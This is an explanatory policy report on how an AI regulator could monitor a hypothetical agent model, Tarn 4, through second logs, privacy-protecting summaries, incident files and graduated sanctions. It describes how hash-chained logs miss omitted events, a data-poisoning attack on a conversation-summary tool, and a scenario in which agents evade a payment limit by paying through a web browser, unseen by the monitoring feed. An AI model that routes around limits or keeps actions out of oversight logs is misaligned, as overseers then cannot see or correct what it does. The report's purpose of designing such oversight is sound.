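A hash chain can show that someone changed an entry, but it can't reveal an event that was never logged. If Tarn's software had left out the $400 payment from the start, the remaining two entries would form a valid chain.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the software that runs an agent and records what it does. The researchers made one such program omit a model reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The program's hash chain passed verification all 28 times. Omissions also occur without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, an unaltered and widely used program, failed to record some replies it had rejected in 19 of 28 runs.

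Reading records carefully is not a reliable way to detect tampering. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and asked people and AI models whether the records had been altered. Panels of three people caught 37 percent of the changes. One model flagged 85 percent, but it also wrongly flagged 42 percent of the unaltered records. When the researchers instead compared records with a second log kept outside the agent's software, they found 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered records.

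Tarn 4's entry therefore names a second record keeper, the cloud company that carries the agents' traffic. The company logs every connection to the outside world, and Tarn's staff can't edit its log. An inspector compares the two logs to find actions that Tarn failed to record, as well as actions in Tarn's log that the cloud company has no record of and that may never have happened.

An inspector can use the comparison to prove a violation more easily than compliance. Zhao shows that one payment without approval disproves the claim that users approve every payment, provided the approval log is complete. To confirm the claim, an inspector needs an independent record of every payment. If a log is missing, it may be impossible to tell whether the claim is true. Even the second log doesn't cover what an agent does inside Tarn's own network.

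### Summaries that protect users

The authority may also want to know what people use Tarn 4 for, such as whether requests about cyberattacks are increasing. AI companies have built tools for finding this out without showing anyone the conversations. Anthropic's tool uses AI models to extract the topic of each conversation, group similar conversations, summarise each group and check the summaries for personal details.

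In a 2026 pilot, three outside research teams used the tool to study about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic (2026) found the process slow and expensive. Badly worded questions could also put conversations into misleading categories, and these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The pilot left out business customers, according to Anthropic's appendix. A registry would have to include them, because businesses run many of the agents it most needs to cover.

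Such filtering reduces the privacy risk but doesn't rule out a leak. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Anthropic's tool by adding specially written chats to its data. They recovered the medical condition from up to 65 percent of the artificial patient chats they targeted. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and restricted access. An outside audit of the pilot had failed to identify any users, but *CLIOPATRA* argues that the audit assumed too weak an attacker.

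Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. It adds random noise so that including or leaving out one conversation can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e*^ε, plus a tiny allowance, δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the factor is about 1.11. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to summaries of chatbot use. Google has since used the method to study its image tools, as *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) describes.

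Because of the noise, the method only works for common events. At ε = 0.1, a count is typically off by about 10. That hardly matters if 1,000 people a day asked about a certain attack, but a true count of 3 could come out as 15. The guarantee also weakens as a person has more conversations in the data, and at ten conversations the factor grows to about 2.7. Tarn can therefore send noisy counts of ordinary uses, but it has to report rare and dangerous events in incident files.

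### Trade secrets and attackers

An incident file may reveal how Tarn trained its model or how its safeguards work. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that companies report less when they fear exposing such secrets. It suggests that standard reports use categories instead of free text, with each category broad enough to include a fair number of reports. That is hard with so few frontier developers. In this design, the public sees the type and number of incidents, and only investigators see the written account. Tarn can ask the authority to withhold more, but it must give a reason, and the authority publishes a list of the fields it withheld.

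A registry that recorded every developer's weaknesses would attract criminals and foreign spies. In June 2026, intruders used a previously unknown software flaw to break into the systems of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the US insurance regulators' organisation. According to NAIC (2026), they took confidential credit ratings and published the stolen data. Some rating agencies stopped sending their data, and the last feeds didn't resume until August. A breach at an AI registry could likewise stop developers from reporting when officials needed their help.

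Good design can limit the damage from a breach. In January 2024 an intruder got into a US government portal that held chemical plants' security plans. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* states that investigators found no evidence of stolen data. The files were encrypted, and the intruder couldn't reach the keys. The AI authority should also encrypt its files and keep the keys where an intruder can't reach them. Leaving the full logs with developers means that one breach can't expose everyone's conversations.

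Collecting less data also has a drawback. The chemical portal held workers' personal details but not their contact information, so the agency had to ask the plants to warn the workers.

### A ladder of sanctions

The authority has four measures, each with its own standard of proof:

| Measure | Trigger | Proof | Appeal | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction order | A breach of a registered limit or reporting rule, without serious danger | One confirmed event | Written objection within 10 days | Fix the fault and send test results |
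| Limits on functions or users | The fault continues, or one function is dangerous | Two independent records, or a test that reproduces the fault | Hearing within 5 days; the limit applies meanwhile | An outside tester clears the function |
| Suspension | A serious danger that limits can't contain | Written findings, with secret evidence for a judge | Lapses after 72 hours unless a judge extends it | Gradual return, starting with low-risk uses |
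| Revocation | Deliberate deception about a serious danger, or repeated failure after suspension | Clear and convincing evidence at a full hearing | Court review before it takes effect; a suspension can continue | New application after a year, naming the old entry |

The authority can skip a step in an emergency, but it must still meet the standard of proof for the measure it chooses. The design requires naming the old entry because some makers of truck logging devices returned under new names after a revocation. All four measures depend on the model being hosted, since nobody can recall downloaded weights.

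Suppose an update to Tarn 4 breaks the step that asks users to approve payments above $100. On the first day, agents make 60 such payments without approval. Tarn notices and sends an incident file on day 3. One payment without a matching approval is enough proof, so the authority orders Tarn to correct the fault within a week.

Tarn releases a fix on day 10, but payments in foreign currencies still go through without approval. The payment company's records confirm 12 such payments, and the authority switches off all payments. Only 30 of the 412 products use the payment function, so the other 382 continue as before. At the hearing, Tarn shows that payments in dollars now work properly, and the authority narrows the limit to foreign currencies.

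On day 24, the cloud company's log shows that agents have been paying in foreign currencies through an ordinary web browser. They have moved $40 million in two days, and none of these payments appeared in Tarn's hourly feed. Officials can't tell which other functions the agents might use to get around the limit, so they suspend the model. A judge reviews the evidence and extends the suspension for two weeks.

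Investigators find that the feed counted only payments made with the official payment tool and missed those made through a browser. The mistake was careless, but nobody meant to deceive the authority, so the authority doesn't revoke the registration. It would have started revocation proceedings if managers had told staff to leave out the browser payments.

To return, Tarn must attempt 10,000 test payments without any going through unapproved. By a standard statistical rule, if there are no failures in *n* independent trials, we can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which here is 0.03 percent. This holds only if the test payments resemble real ones, so the outside tester must include payments made through browsers and in foreign currencies. Tarn 4 then returns as a chatbot, and later as an agent.

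### Businesses that depend on the model

A sudden withdrawal harms customers who did nothing wrong, as Legion LegalTech complained when Fable was withdrawn. If each of the 412 products loses its owner $50,000 a day, a two-week suspension costs the owners $288 million. Switching off only payments for the same period would cost the 30 affected businesses $21 million. The difference is a good reason to try a narrow limit first, unless the danger is so great that waiting could do more harm.

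The registered fallback can reduce the harm further. During the suspension, Tarn sends customers' requests to Tarn 3, and the authority checks that the older model doesn't have the same fault. After their breach, the insurance regulators couldn't update many of the investment ratings that insurers need for their accounts, so they similarly let insurers use the ratings from the day before the suspension. They later extended some filing deadlines.

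A fallback won't suit every user. A hospital may have tested its software only with Tarn 4, and switching models overnight could be more dangerous than the fault. The authority should be able to exempt users like this if they don't use the faulty function and accept closer monitoring.

### When penalties discourage reports

Tarn reported the first fault itself and soon lost part of its business. Another company might conclude that Tarn should have kept quiet. Suppose the authority's measures cost a company $20 million whenever officials learn of a fault, and a company that reports the fault itself pays no fine. If a hidden fault has a 10 percent chance of being discovered, the fine must exceed $180 million before reporting is cheaper on average. If the chance is 50 percent, a fine of just over $20 million is enough. A second log that makes discovery more likely can therefore encourage honest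 reporting more than a very large fine can.

A safe harbour can remove the fine for a company that reports early, but it shouldn't prevent limits that protect the public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that some regimes reduce penalties, under certain conditions, for violations that a company discovers through systematic audits.

Indian guidelines propose a national AI incident database to which people can report without threat of a penalty, while two Brazilian provisions let officials order corrections after an incident. EU aviation law requires reports and protects the people who make them, so a duty to report doesn't have to depend on fear of punishment.
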